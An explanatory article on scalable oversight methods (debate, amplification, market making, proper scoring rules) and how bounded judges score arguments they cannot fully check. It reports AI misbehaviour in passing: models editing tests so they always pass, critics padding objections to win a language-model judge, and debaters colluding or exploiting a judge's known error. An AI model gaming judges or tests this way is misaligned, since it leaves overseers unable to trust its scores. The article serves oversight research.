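# How debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling score arguments that a judge cannot fully check

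## What does a judge score when an argument is too long to check?

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling are methods for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot fully check. All three replace one hard judgement with easier ones and use AI models to help with those. Researchers call the wider problem of how people, or weaker models, can supervise a system that works faster or knows more than they do scalable oversight.

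The problem arises because much of modern training depends on scores. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each of which receives a score (the reward), and training adjusts the model to produce high-scoring kinds of output more often. For some tasks a program can compute the score, for instance by comparing the answer to a sum with the known result. For many others no such program exists, so developers rely on people who rate outputs, a second model that has learned to predict those ratings, or a language model that acts as the rater. Training uses only the scores, not what the developers meant, so if the scores are wrong in a consistent way, the model learns the error.

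OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of a reward reinforcing a habit that nobody intended. The company's models had begun to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and investigators traced this to a reward designed to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words than to outputs for the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, yet the habit also grew in outputs where the reward had never applied. A score that doesn't account for a bad inference halfway through a long argument can reinforce it in the same way, and such an inference is harder to spot than a goblin.

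### The bounded judge

The judge is the person or model whose verdict sets the score. A judge is bounded when it has too little time, knowledge or computing power to check the whole argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a training method, explains when these limits become a problem. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. They cannot demonstrate a robot's backflip, but they can recognize a good one. On harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether even the finished result is right, because any flaws are too subtle to find without help.

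*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a large change to a computer program. One model, the proposer, offers an answer, which here is a long and complex pull request (a proposed change to the program's code). Having an expert review every such change during training would cost too much, so a second model, the critic, reviews the answer and attacks it. Both models are debaters, and each receives a reward that depends on the judge's verdict on their exchange.

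The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The proposer traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right. The critic then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program uses), and claims that the library does not behave as the proposer says. The proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production environment, where the program runs, has a different version of the library from the one in the documentation. A human judge can look up the version and decide who is right about it, even though the judge has not read the pull request and may not be able to follow it.

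Human reviewers in ordinary companies are already judges who cannot check everything. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though He, Agarwal and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects.

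Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at another large company. Of those who answered the questions about difficulties, 47% said that at least half the time they met changes that were too large, and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. One developer said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". These reviewers weren't scoring a model for training, but a training process that used their approvals as rewards would reward a lot of code that nobody had examined closely.

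### A claim as a tree

To reason about what a narrow check can establish, theorists draw the argument as a tree. The claim at the top breaks down into smaller claims, the sub-claims, and these break down again until each one is small enough to judge directly. The whole tree is a decomposition of the top claim. For the code change, with details filled in for illustration, it might look like this:

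```
The code change is correct
├─ A. The new function returns the right values
│  ├─ A1. Its own lines do what they should
│  ├─ A2. It uses the library as the documentation prescribes
│  └─ A3. Production runs the version in the documentation
├─ B. The rest of the program uses the function properly
│  ├─ B1. Every caller passes valid input
│  ├─ B2. Every caller handles errors
│  └─ B3. No caller relies on the old behaviour
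└─ C. The change harms nothing else
   ├─ C1. It leaves stored data intact
   ├─ C2. It opens no security hole
   └─ C3. It does not slow the program down
```

A tree also needs an aggregation rule, which turns the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim above them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard requirement that the rule must return the correct answer to a claim when the answers to its sub-claims are correct. Everyone agrees on the rule before the debate starts, but the tree usually grows during the debate.

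The natural rule for the code change is "all must be true". If A3 is false, then A is false, and so is the claim at the top. Under the rule "most must be true", A would still count as true by two to one, which is unacceptable for software. Li and colleagues use the majority rule for a different kind of claim, that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the correct published papers in a field support it. A single bad paper should not overturn that conclusion.

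In the mathematics, theorists replace the judge at the bottom of the tree with a human-judgement oracle, a black box that answers an algorithm's small yes-or-no questions. The debaters may consult the oracle too, but *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that in practice a debater predicts what a human would say, using what it learned in training, while a question from the judge's side takes a real person's time. So the human time needed for training depends only on how many questions the judge's side asks, however long the models' computations are.

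The oracle is an idealisation, more so for some leaves than others. A3 is close to the best case, since anyone with access to the system can look it up. C2 can't be looked up that way, and a real tree would have to break it down much further. Some questions may never become easy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI system is secretly pursuing its own aims. Experts may disagree about that however finely the task is divided. The paper says decomposition still helps if each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but leaves open how often that holds for alignment research.

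This tree has nine leaves, but one with ten sub-claims per claim over six levels would have a million, and a judge who checked one leaf would see almost none of the argument. A judge who checks A3 in the nine-leaf tree and finds it false has refuted the top claim, because the rule requires every leaf to be true. If A3 is true, the judge has learned nothing directly about the other eight leaves.

The true answer to one leaf is evidence about the other leaves only because the critic chose which leaf to attack. A critic rewarded for winning has reason to attack the weakest leaf it can find, so if it chose A3 and A3 is correct, the other leaves probably are too. Irving and colleagues similarly write that a single path through the tree is evidence about the whole if strong opponents choose it. The inference requires a critic that is both motivated and able to find a flaw if there is one. They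 state this condition as a claim about the game, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

### Completeness and soundness

The protocol for such an exchange specifies who speaks when, what the judge sees, and how the verdict turns into a reward, which is called the scoring rule. When participants report probabilities, a scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability earns the highest expected score. Theorists want a protocol to have completeness, meaning that an honest participant with a correct claim can win whatever the opponent does, and soundness, meaning that an honest critic can defeat a false claim whatever the proposer does.

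Completeness and soundness are useful only together. A reviewer who approves every pull request has perfect completeness but no soundness, and one who rejects every pull request has the reverse.

When the judge's answers or the protocol involve chance, neither property can be absolute. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore defines them with two numbers, *c* and *s*, where 1 ≥ *c* > ½ > *s* ≥ 0. If the claim is true, an honest proposer gets it accepted with probability at least *c* against any opponent. If the claim is false, an honest critic keeps that probability to at most *s*. The gap between the numbers matters more than their size, because repeating the debate widens it. For example, if *c* = 2/3 and *s* = 1/3, and the majority result of three independent debates decides, a true claim wins with probability at least 20/27, about 74%, and a false one with probability at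 most 7/27, about 26%. More repetitions widen the gap further.

An honest participant has to be able to win with a reasonable amount of work. A guarantee that holds only if the critic inspects all million leaves is no use to a critic that can't, and much of the theory since 2018 has been about removing that assumption. The definitions also describe only what an honest participant *can* do. Whether training produces models that play the honest strategy depends on the incentives and on how the learning goes.

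### Persuasive, correct or well reasoned

A high score for the code change most directly shows that the judge sided with the proposer. What persuaded the judge can have little to do with the change's merits. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that reward models, which learn from human ratings, tend to favour longer responses, and that tired raters may fall back on length as a sign of quality. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw something similar with a language model as judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Judge hacking means raising a judge's score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

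Developers usually want the score to track whether the answer is correct, but the two can differ greatly. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with known answers, which they hid from the training process so that they could compare the score with the truth. When the game had no critic, the score kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Even an automatic check can fail in this way. Li and colleagues point out that models in slightly misconfigured programming environments often edit the tests so that they always pass, which earns full marks for code that does not work.

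Sound reasoning, in which each step supports the next, is different again. Suppose production runs an older version of the library and the critic never notices, but the function happens to behave identically in both versions. The code works and the judge approves it, but the proposer's argument from the documentation was bad. Strictly, the tree was faulty too, since A turned out true with A3 false. Li and colleagues give another example, in which a model doing social science computes hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then reports the most surprising one. The finding might be true, but the analysis would not be a good reason to believe it, and a model that learned to work this way would mislead its users on other questions.

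A sound protocol protects against false claims, but it does not guarantee sound reasoning. A true claim can pass with a bad argument behind it. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge explicitly decided whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was.

### Training a model and deciding a case

A debate can be used to train a model or to check its output after training, and these uses call for different kinds of reliability. In training, the judge's verdict becomes a reward. Irving and colleagues note that after training the model can simply give its answer without a debate. In the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the critic still checks the proposer's output after training, but the human no longer takes part. Users trust the output unless the critic points out a flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether a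 weak judge gives better reward labels in training after seeing a debate than after seeing the answer alone.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) covers one-off use, in which a person must decide whether to accept a single answer. The person carries out checks and may make mistakes, so the paper's guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

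Training can tolerate scattered mistakes. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the payoff as a random quantity that tracks correctness only imperfectly, and argue that this is enough if the incentives still lead the debaters to answer correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) likewise suggests that debate training might suffice where a small number of mistakes is acceptable. Training cannot tolerate a consistent mistake, however, because the model gets many attempts to find it and is rewarded each time it does. The engineer about to merge a pull request is in nearly the opposite position, because a judge that is right on average doesn't help much if it is wrong about this change, while a single decision does not by itself teach the model to exploit the judge.

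In both cases, somebody uses the score from a narrow check to draw a conclusion about an argument that nobody has read in full. When does a high score show that the reasoning is good?

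## What payment rule makes it worthwhile to report true beliefs?

A judge who cannot check an argument has to rely on what the debaters say about it, so the scoring rule must give them a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a model has investigated sub-claim A3 of the code change, that production runs the documented version of the library, and assigns it a probability of 70%. The developers want it to report 0.7, but whether that report earns the highest expected payment depends on how the payment varies with the report and with whether A3 is true. The payment can be money, a place in a ranking or, for a model in training, the reward.

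### Proper scoring rules

Under the Brier rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A model that reports 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 if A3 is true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is false. Since the model assigns A3 a probability of 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 1, the penalty is 0 if A3 is true and 1 if it is false, so the expected penalty is 0.30.

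A simpler, linear rule sets the score equal to the probability that the report gave to the truth, but this rewards exaggeration. If the model's true belief is 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if it reports 0.7, but 0.70 if it reports 1. The table adds the logarithmic rule, under which the score is the logarithm (here to base 2) of the same probability.

| Report, when the true belief is 0.7 | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) | Expected linear score (higher is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) |
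|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.58 | −0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.66 | −1.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −∞ |

If the model believes the claim with probability *q* and reports *r*, its expected Brier penalty is *q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*², which equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)². The first term comes from the model's own uncertainty and does not depend on its report. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *r* = *q*. The expected linear score, by contrast, is (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*r*. This is a straight line in *r*, so the model does best by reporting 1 if *q* is above one half and 0 if it is below.

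A proper rule can let other reports earn as much on average as the true belief. A flat fee for any report, for example, is proper but gives nobody a reason to be honest. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) reserves the term "strictly proper" for rules under which every report other than the true belief earns less on average. The Brier and logarithmic rules are both strictly proper. They differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes, since the Brier penalty never exceeds 1 and the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

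Even a strictly proper rule penalises small misreports only slightly. If a model's true belief is 0.7, reporting 0.75 raises its expected Brier penalty by only 0.05² = 0.0025. The model might still exaggerate if a more confident report brought some other benefit, such as making a judge more likely to approve its code.

### Paying a prover whose answer nobody checks

A scoring rule also needs an outcome to compare the report with. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) shows how to supply one for computations far too large for the person who wants the answer. Following a custom in computer science, the paper calls that person Arthur and the powerful prover Merlin. Merlin wants only to make as much money as possible. Arthur never checks Merlin's answer, but he designs the payment so that Merlin earns the most, on average, by giving the right one.

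The main example is a counting problem. A logical formula contains *n* yes-or-no variables, and Arthur wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ ways to fill them in make the formula true. He can easily test one but doesn't have time to test them all. Merlin announces a number *y*. Arthur then tosses *n* coins to choose one way of filling in the variables, tests it, and pays Merlin by the Brier rule, as if Merlin had forecast a success with probability *r* = *y*/2ⁿ. With a constant added to keep payments from going negative, Merlin receives 2 − 2(1 − *r*)² if the test succeeds and 2 − 2*r*² if it fails. The true chance of success is the true count divided by 2ⁿ, so Merlin maximises his expected payment by announcing the true count.

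Three variables can be filled in eight ways. If six of these work, Merlin's expected payment is 1.625 if he says six and about 1.594 if he says seven. With 20 variables, a count that is off by one lowers his expected payment by less than two trillionths of a unit. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, point out that an honest prover may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one, so a real provider might not bother to be honest.

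They therefore measure a protocol by its utility gap. If the total payment is at most 1 and the utility gap is *u*, a prover who causes a wrong answer loses more than 1/*u*, so a small *u* means a strong incentive. For some classes of problem, they give protocols whose utility gap stays constant as the input grows. They also show that if the expected payments for true and false claims differ enough, the verifier can accept or reject instead of paying, with the usual guarantees of completeness and soundness.

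Asking several questions in a row gives Merlin another reason to lie, because an early lie might lead to more profitable questions later. Azar and Micali remove this incentive by shrinking the payments from round to round. If any lie costs Merlin at least Δ in the current round, they multiply each round's payment by Δ/(1 + Δ) relative to the one before, which keeps the total he can still earn in later rounds below Δ. Late rounds therefore pay almost nothing. With Δ = 0.01, the third round pays less than a ten-thousandth of what the first does.

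A developer could use the same trick on part of the code change by asking the model what share of inputs the new function handles correctly, then testing one input at random. But if the true share is 99.9% and the model says 100%, its expected loss from overstating it is two millionths of a unit, which is probably too small to distinguish from training noise. For many sub-claims, such as C2 (the change opens no security hole), no single random test produces an outcome to score against.

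### Betting on the judge's verdict

When no fact is available to settle a payment, a judge's opinion can settle it instead. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, devised a scheme in which two people who disagree bet on what a judge would conclude, so the judge has to examine only some of their disputes.

Disagreement is enough to make people willing to bet. Suppose the proposer believes the judge would approve the code change with probability 0.7, and the critic believes the probability is 0.4. Each agrees to pay the other an amount equal to their own Brier penalty. The proposer expects to pay 0.21 and receive 0.30, while the critic expects to pay 0.24 and receive 0.33. Each therefore expects to gain 0.09, the square of the difference between their beliefs. Since neither can influence what the other pays, each does best to report honestly.

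In Christiano's version, the judge bets against each side. The judge could decide the dispute after a day's study but would rather avoid it, so the judge offers each side a $100 bet at even odds on the verdict. If one side refuses, the judge treats the matter as settled. If both accept, the judge asks for longer odds. Suppose each side thinks it has a two-thirds chance of winning and will stake $200 to win $100. The judge can take both bets, collect $200 from the loser, pay $100 to the winner and keep $100 whatever the verdict.

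At low stakes this proves little, because a debater might overpay by a few dollars to win the judge over. The judge therefore keeps raising the stakes until the two sides' odds meet or the guaranteed profit is large enough to pay for the judge's time. If the odds meet, the judge adopts that probability without hearing the case. Otherwise, the judge hears it. The profit is the same whichever side wins, so it gives the judge no reason to favour either.

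A judge who does hear the case may still need help, because the arguments will rest on facts that would each take another day to check. Either side can then offer a short summary of the evidence on one point, and the other can offer a rival summary. They bet on which summary the judge would find more helpful, and the judge again either accepts the odds or investigates, with further summaries and bets if necessary. Christiano gives the example of a dispute about the number of trees in North America. Someone who lies about the total must also lie about at least one country, then about a region of that country, and eventually about a particular hill, where the disagreement is easy to resolve.

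In a long argument, the debaters bet with points that stand for minutes of the judge's attention, and a debater who runs out can make no more claims. An honest debater could run out through bad luck, so Christiano suggests that with *N* comparable claims, no stake should exceed roughly 1/√*N* of the total points. With 100 claims, each stake could be a tenth of the total, so the stakes would add up to ten times the judge's available attention. Recursion can increase that ratio exponentially.

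The judge can safely check less only if both debaters are good at forecasting the verdict and disagree when one of them is wrong. If they share a mistake or collude, they offer the same odds and the judge never checks the claim. Christiano also left open how the judge would know in advance how long a dispute will take to resolve. Most importantly, the judge's verdict has to be reliable, because the debaters bet on what the judge would believe, not on the facts themselves.

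### A market in the judge's final belief

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training two models. One, the predictor, estimates the probability that a human judge will answer yes to a question at the end of the procedure. The other, the adversary, writes an argument intended to move that estimate as far as possible. The predictor revises its forecast and the adversary tries again until the forecast stops changing. The judge then answers after seeing all the arguments, and the predictor is scored against that answer. After training, the developers discard the adversary and use the predictor's forecasts.

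The forecast works like a price. If a share costs 50 cents and pays $1 on a yes, a trader who knows an argument that would raise the chance of a yes to 80% can buy the share, present the argument and expect to gain 30 cents. A price that has stopped moving therefore suggests that nobody has another argument that would change the judge's mind.

For this to work, the adversary must optimize only for the effect of its current argument, a restriction that Hubinger calls myopia. An adversary that planned ahead could release its information in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each. An earlier idea of Katja Grace's, paying an untrusted expert whenever the expert's information changes the buyer's mind, had the same problem. Hubinger sees the restriction as an advantage because it should be easier to detect whether a model plans over several steps at all than how far ahead it plans.

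The forecast might never settle, though, because the adversary would earn nothing once the predictor gave a stable answer. It would therefore have a reason to choose its arguments unpredictably and keep the forecast moving. A comment on Hubinger's post objects that the judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments they have actually read. In a debate, the judge only has to say which of two arguments is better, so a short exchange can stand in for a very large tree of arguments. A judge whose mind no longer changes may also still be wrong, since Hubinger accepts that false arguments might convince the judge more than true ones.

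Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version with existing language models and no further training. The same model played both parts, giving a probability for a claim and then arguing against its own figure. This continued until its last three figures lay within 0.2 of each other, or for at most ten rounds. For Qwen models, accuracy on five sets of questions rose by 6% to 10% on average. The gains for GPT and Llama models were mostly smaller, and gpt-oss-20b did worse on four of the five sets.

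These results provide little evidence about the incentives in Hubinger's proposal. The models stated their own view of the claim, with no separate judge to predict, and earned no reward for being right. Gho and colleagues also assumed good faith from both parts and did not test a deceptive adversary. Their stopping rule was also loose, since it would have counted a forecast that moved between 45% and 65% as settled.

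### One debate, two scoring rules

In the experiment by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge and the debaters had different scoring rules. The judges were people answering questions about science-fiction stories that they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, and could reveal short quotations. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to stop or continue. At the end, the judge received

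log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Each debater received

log₂(*pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the judge's final probability for the answer that debater *i* had to defend. The scores determined places on leaderboards, not pay.

A judge who continues three times and ends with 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.30. With 90% on the wrong answer, the score is about −3.47. The length penalty is the same whatever the judge reports, so it affects when to stop but not whether to report honestly, and Michael and colleagues prove that the rule is strictly proper. Without the penalty, the debaters could eventually quote the whole story, and the judge would no longer be the weaker party. Michael and colleagues set the penalty at 0.05 per round so that a judge who is 90% confident would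 still gain from another round that raised this by two percentage points. Judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser, but they often stopped too early, perhaps because another round also took effort, which the formula didn't include.

The debaters had no length penalty, because one who expected to lose could have improved their score by losing quickly, perhaps by arguing badly on purpose. Their formula resembles the judge's, but it takes the logarithm of the judge's belief rather than of a probability the debater reports, so a debater scores higher by being more persuasive, whichever answer they are defending. The game is not zero-sum, because the debaters' scores add up to −2 if the judge ends undecided and to about −3.47 if the judge ends at 90% to 10%. Two debaters who cooperated to maximize their combined score would therefore leave the judge undecided.

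The judge's rule could reward accuracy only because the experimenters already knew the correct answers. If nobody can answer a question yet, the debaters' formula can still be used, but there is no known answer to score the judge against.

### Making each side produce its evidence

A judge can also learn from which arguments each side is able to make, without asking anyone for a probability. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) models a judge who knows which situations are possible and how likely each one is, but not which is real. The real situation determines which arguments each side can make, and neither side can fake evidence. The judge first publishes a rule that sets each side's chance of winning for every pair of arguments. Each side then picks the argument most likely to win, and the rule's error is the chance that the wrong side wins.

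Their example is a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 historical cases to support their answer and the other has eight, but the politician does not know which economist is which and has time to check only four cases from each. Both can supply four, so asking for any four would not show who has more. Suppose the politician instead announces a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with economics, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that fit, just as someone with more raffle tickets is more likely to win.

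The politician can do this systematically by publicly ranking every possible set of four cases at random and letting the higher-ranked set win. An economist with 32 cases can choose four in 35,960 ways, while one with eight cases can do so in only 70, so the economist with less evidence wins about 0.2% of the time. If the rule ranked single cases, that economist would win 20% of the time.

If both economists also know exactly which cases the other has, the politician can reduce the error to below 0.004%. The politician marks about 0.45% of the possible sets at random. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and for each pair of marked sets, a coin toss made in advance decides the winner. The economist with 32 cases has about 162 marked sets on average, while the other usually has none. If the weaker side does have one, the stronger side can almost always find a marked set that beats it.

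Heckett and Conitzer also prove that, when the sides do not know each other's evidence, in some cases no rule can push the error below *n*/2*m*, where *m* is the smallest number of arguments the right side might have and *n* is the largest number the wrong side might have. Deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Even the minimum-wage example requires a table of rewards with about 65 million rows and as many columns.

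The method measures how much evidence each side has, so it helps only if the correct side has more. That is true by definition in the example, where the politician wants to know which conclusion most of the cases support. In a dispute about the code change, a proposer could cite thousands of inputs that the function handles correctly, while the critic has only the one that breaks it. If the judge cannot tell real evidence from invented evidence, a dishonest debater can invent an unlimited amount.

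### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

A proper scoring rule elicits beliefs about whatever outcome determines the score. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to A3 being true, but only a 30% probability to the judge ruling it true, because the judge will consult an out-of-date status page. If the facts determine the Brier penalty, the model minimises its expected penalty by reporting 0.9. If the judge's ruling determines it, the model's expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.3 and 0.57 for reporting 0.9. The rule is strictly proper in both cases, but in the second it rewards the model for accurately predicting the judge's mistake.

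A different proper scoring rule does not help. In Christiano's scheme, two debaters who both knew about the status page would bet on the same wrong verdict, so their odds would match and the judge would never investigate. Hubinger's predictor would also settle on the wrong verdict, unless the adversary had an argument that would correct the mistake. Any protocol that scores probabilities on sub-claims against the judge's answers has the same limit.

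It does help if the judge picks a few sub-claims at random, examines them thoroughly and bases payments only on those. The debaters would not know which sub-claims the judge would pick, so they would have to forecast the result of a thorough examination for every one. A careful judge would find the right version of the library for A3 but might still miss the security hole in C2. A debater who expected the judge to miss it would do best to report that the code is safe.

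## How do debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling score an answer through its parts?

Rewarding a model for honest reports on single sub-claims does not by itself produce a score for the whole answer. In debate, two models argue until they reach one small dispute that decides the outcome. In amplification, a judge builds an answer from a model's sub-answers, and the model learns to give that answer directly. In recursive reward modelling, models trained on easier tasks help the judge rate the answer.

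### Debate follows one branch

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two debaters each choose an answer to a question, and both may choose the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Because human time is expensive, a model that has learned to predict the judge's verdicts can decide most of the debates.

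"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she loses. She can't switch to Hawaii, even if Hawaii beats both, because Bali was enough to defeat her claim about Alaska. Each reply follows one branch of the tree of possible arguments and drops the rest, so the debate never covers beaches or the Alaskan summer.

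A debater loses if the opponent exposes one flaw, however many good arguments the debater made. A debater who faces an argument with 64 parts can therefore attack the part that looks false and ignore the other 63. In human debating contests, by contrast, a team loses marks if it leaves any of its opponents' arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues expect that some judges will need explicit instructions to decide a debate on a single flaw, since people may go on believing an emotionally powerful point after the opponent has shown that another point was misleading.

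The rule suits an argument in which every part must be true, but it works less well for a case built from many pieces of weak evidence, because refuting one piece barely weakens the case. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

Some questions need more turns than the debate allows. The judge should then reward a debater who admits this and can defend the admission. For example, if the question is who wins a board game with perfect play, Alice can claim that 100 moves won't settle it. She and Bob then play, and Bob refutes her claim if he wins within 100 moves.

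A score that depends only on winning gives a debater who is behind a reason to gamble on a misleading argument, much as a losing Go player starts a risky fight. A graded score between −1 and 1 would discourage gambles that make the result worse on average, because they would lower the debater's expected score.

### What perfect debaters could prove

To find out how much a judge could learn from such short exchanges, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

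A program of this kind that works alone can solve the problems in the complexity class P. If a model proposes a solution and the program only checks it, together they can solve the problems in NP, which include many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With a second model that attacks the proposal, the top claim is true if

there is a proposal *x* such that, for every objection *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

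where *q* is the question, *H* is the judge and 1 means that the judge sides with the proposer. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and so extends the range of problems. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists believe that there are far more of them than there are in NP.

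Counting prime numbers shows how a short debate can settle a large computation. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to split her total, and says four lie between 1 and 8 and three between 9 and 16. Bob challenges the count for 9 to 16. Alice splits it into one prime between 9 and 12 and two between 13 and 16, and Bob challenges the count for 13 to 16. Alice says there is one prime among 13 and 14 and one among 15 and 16. Bob challenges the last pair, Alice names 15, and the judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5. The judge has checked only a few sums and a single number. Each challenge halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a trillion would take about 40 challenges.

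Bob can win this way only if he knows which half contains the error, and for a trillion numbers he would have to work out the counts himself, which the theorem assumes he can do. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with PSPACE an analogy and do not expect real models to solve every problem in the class. In the version of debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, an honest debater needs only polynomial time and must be able to win even against an opponent with unlimited time.

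Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. In one of their protocols, a debater writes out the result of every step in a computation and the opponent names one step as wrong. The judge reads which step it is, its claimed result and the two values that went into it. If the computation has *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits (symbols of the transcript), which is 23 for a million steps. They also prove that for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. However, the debaters again have unlimited power, and the proof doesn't limit how long a person might need to think about the disputed step.

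### Arguing about a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested the game without any language, on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained a judge, a small neural network, to recognise a digit from a few of its light pixels, chosen at random. The two debaters saw the whole image. The honest debater named the correct digit and the liar named a different one. The debaters took turns revealing light pixels, and the judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated as more likely.

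| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit first | Debate, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The figures for debate are the share of images on which the honest debater won. To win on an image, it had to beat all nine possible lies. The liar did much better when it didn't name a digit in advance, because it could adapt its lie during the game and would win if the judge chose any wrong digit.

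Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. Debaters could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, for instance, probably because they could reveal only light pixels. An honest debater could have disproved the 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules didn't allow it. So if the rules exclude the evidence that would refute a lie, a judge can choose wrongly even when all the evidence shown is real.

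In this experiment, a search program with no training in debate chose the debaters' moves. It had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move, so the results describe nearly perfect play against a judge that never changed. Unlike debaters who use words and can lie about almost anything, neither side could lie about a pixel.

### Amplification copies an assisted judge

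*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes amplification, which, unlike debate, has no opponent. A judge who can't answer a hard question alone asks copies of a model a fixed number of sub-questions, one after another, and then answers the original question. The model is then trained to produce the same answer without the sub-questions. It is scored on how well it predicts the assisted judge's answer, so being persuasive doesn't raise its score.

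Amplify^*H*(*X*) stands for the judge *H* working with several copies of the current model *X*. At first *X* answers at random, so the judge gets no useful help. *X* then learns the answers the judge can give unaided, the judge uses these to answer slightly harder questions, and *X* learns to answer those too. A second model learns to imitate how the judge chooses sub-questions and combines the answers, and it replaces the judge for most of the training.

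For example, a judge might have to decide which of two public transport designs is better for a city. The judge might ask about the usefulness, cost and risks of each design. A copy of the model that receives the question about cost can use what it learned about building and maintenance in earlier rounds. Weighing cost against usefulness requires a value judgement, which the model learns from how the judge combines the answers. The sub-questions only have to make the assisted judge somewhat better than the model alone, even if they are an inefficient way to solve the problem.

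Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic tasks. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model has to say where an item ends up after up to 63 moves. To find where it is after 32 moves, the judge asks where it is after 16, then where an item starting there would be after 16 more. Amplification solved all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than training on the correct answers. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the judge and about twice as much computation per question.

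The judge in these experiments was a short program that always broke up the question correctly, and the simplest questions always received the right answer. The results therefore provide no evidence about whether people can break up messy questions, or about what happens when the simplest questions are answered wrongly. Even so, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of sub-questions, because the assisted judge can only be right if several sub-answers are correct.

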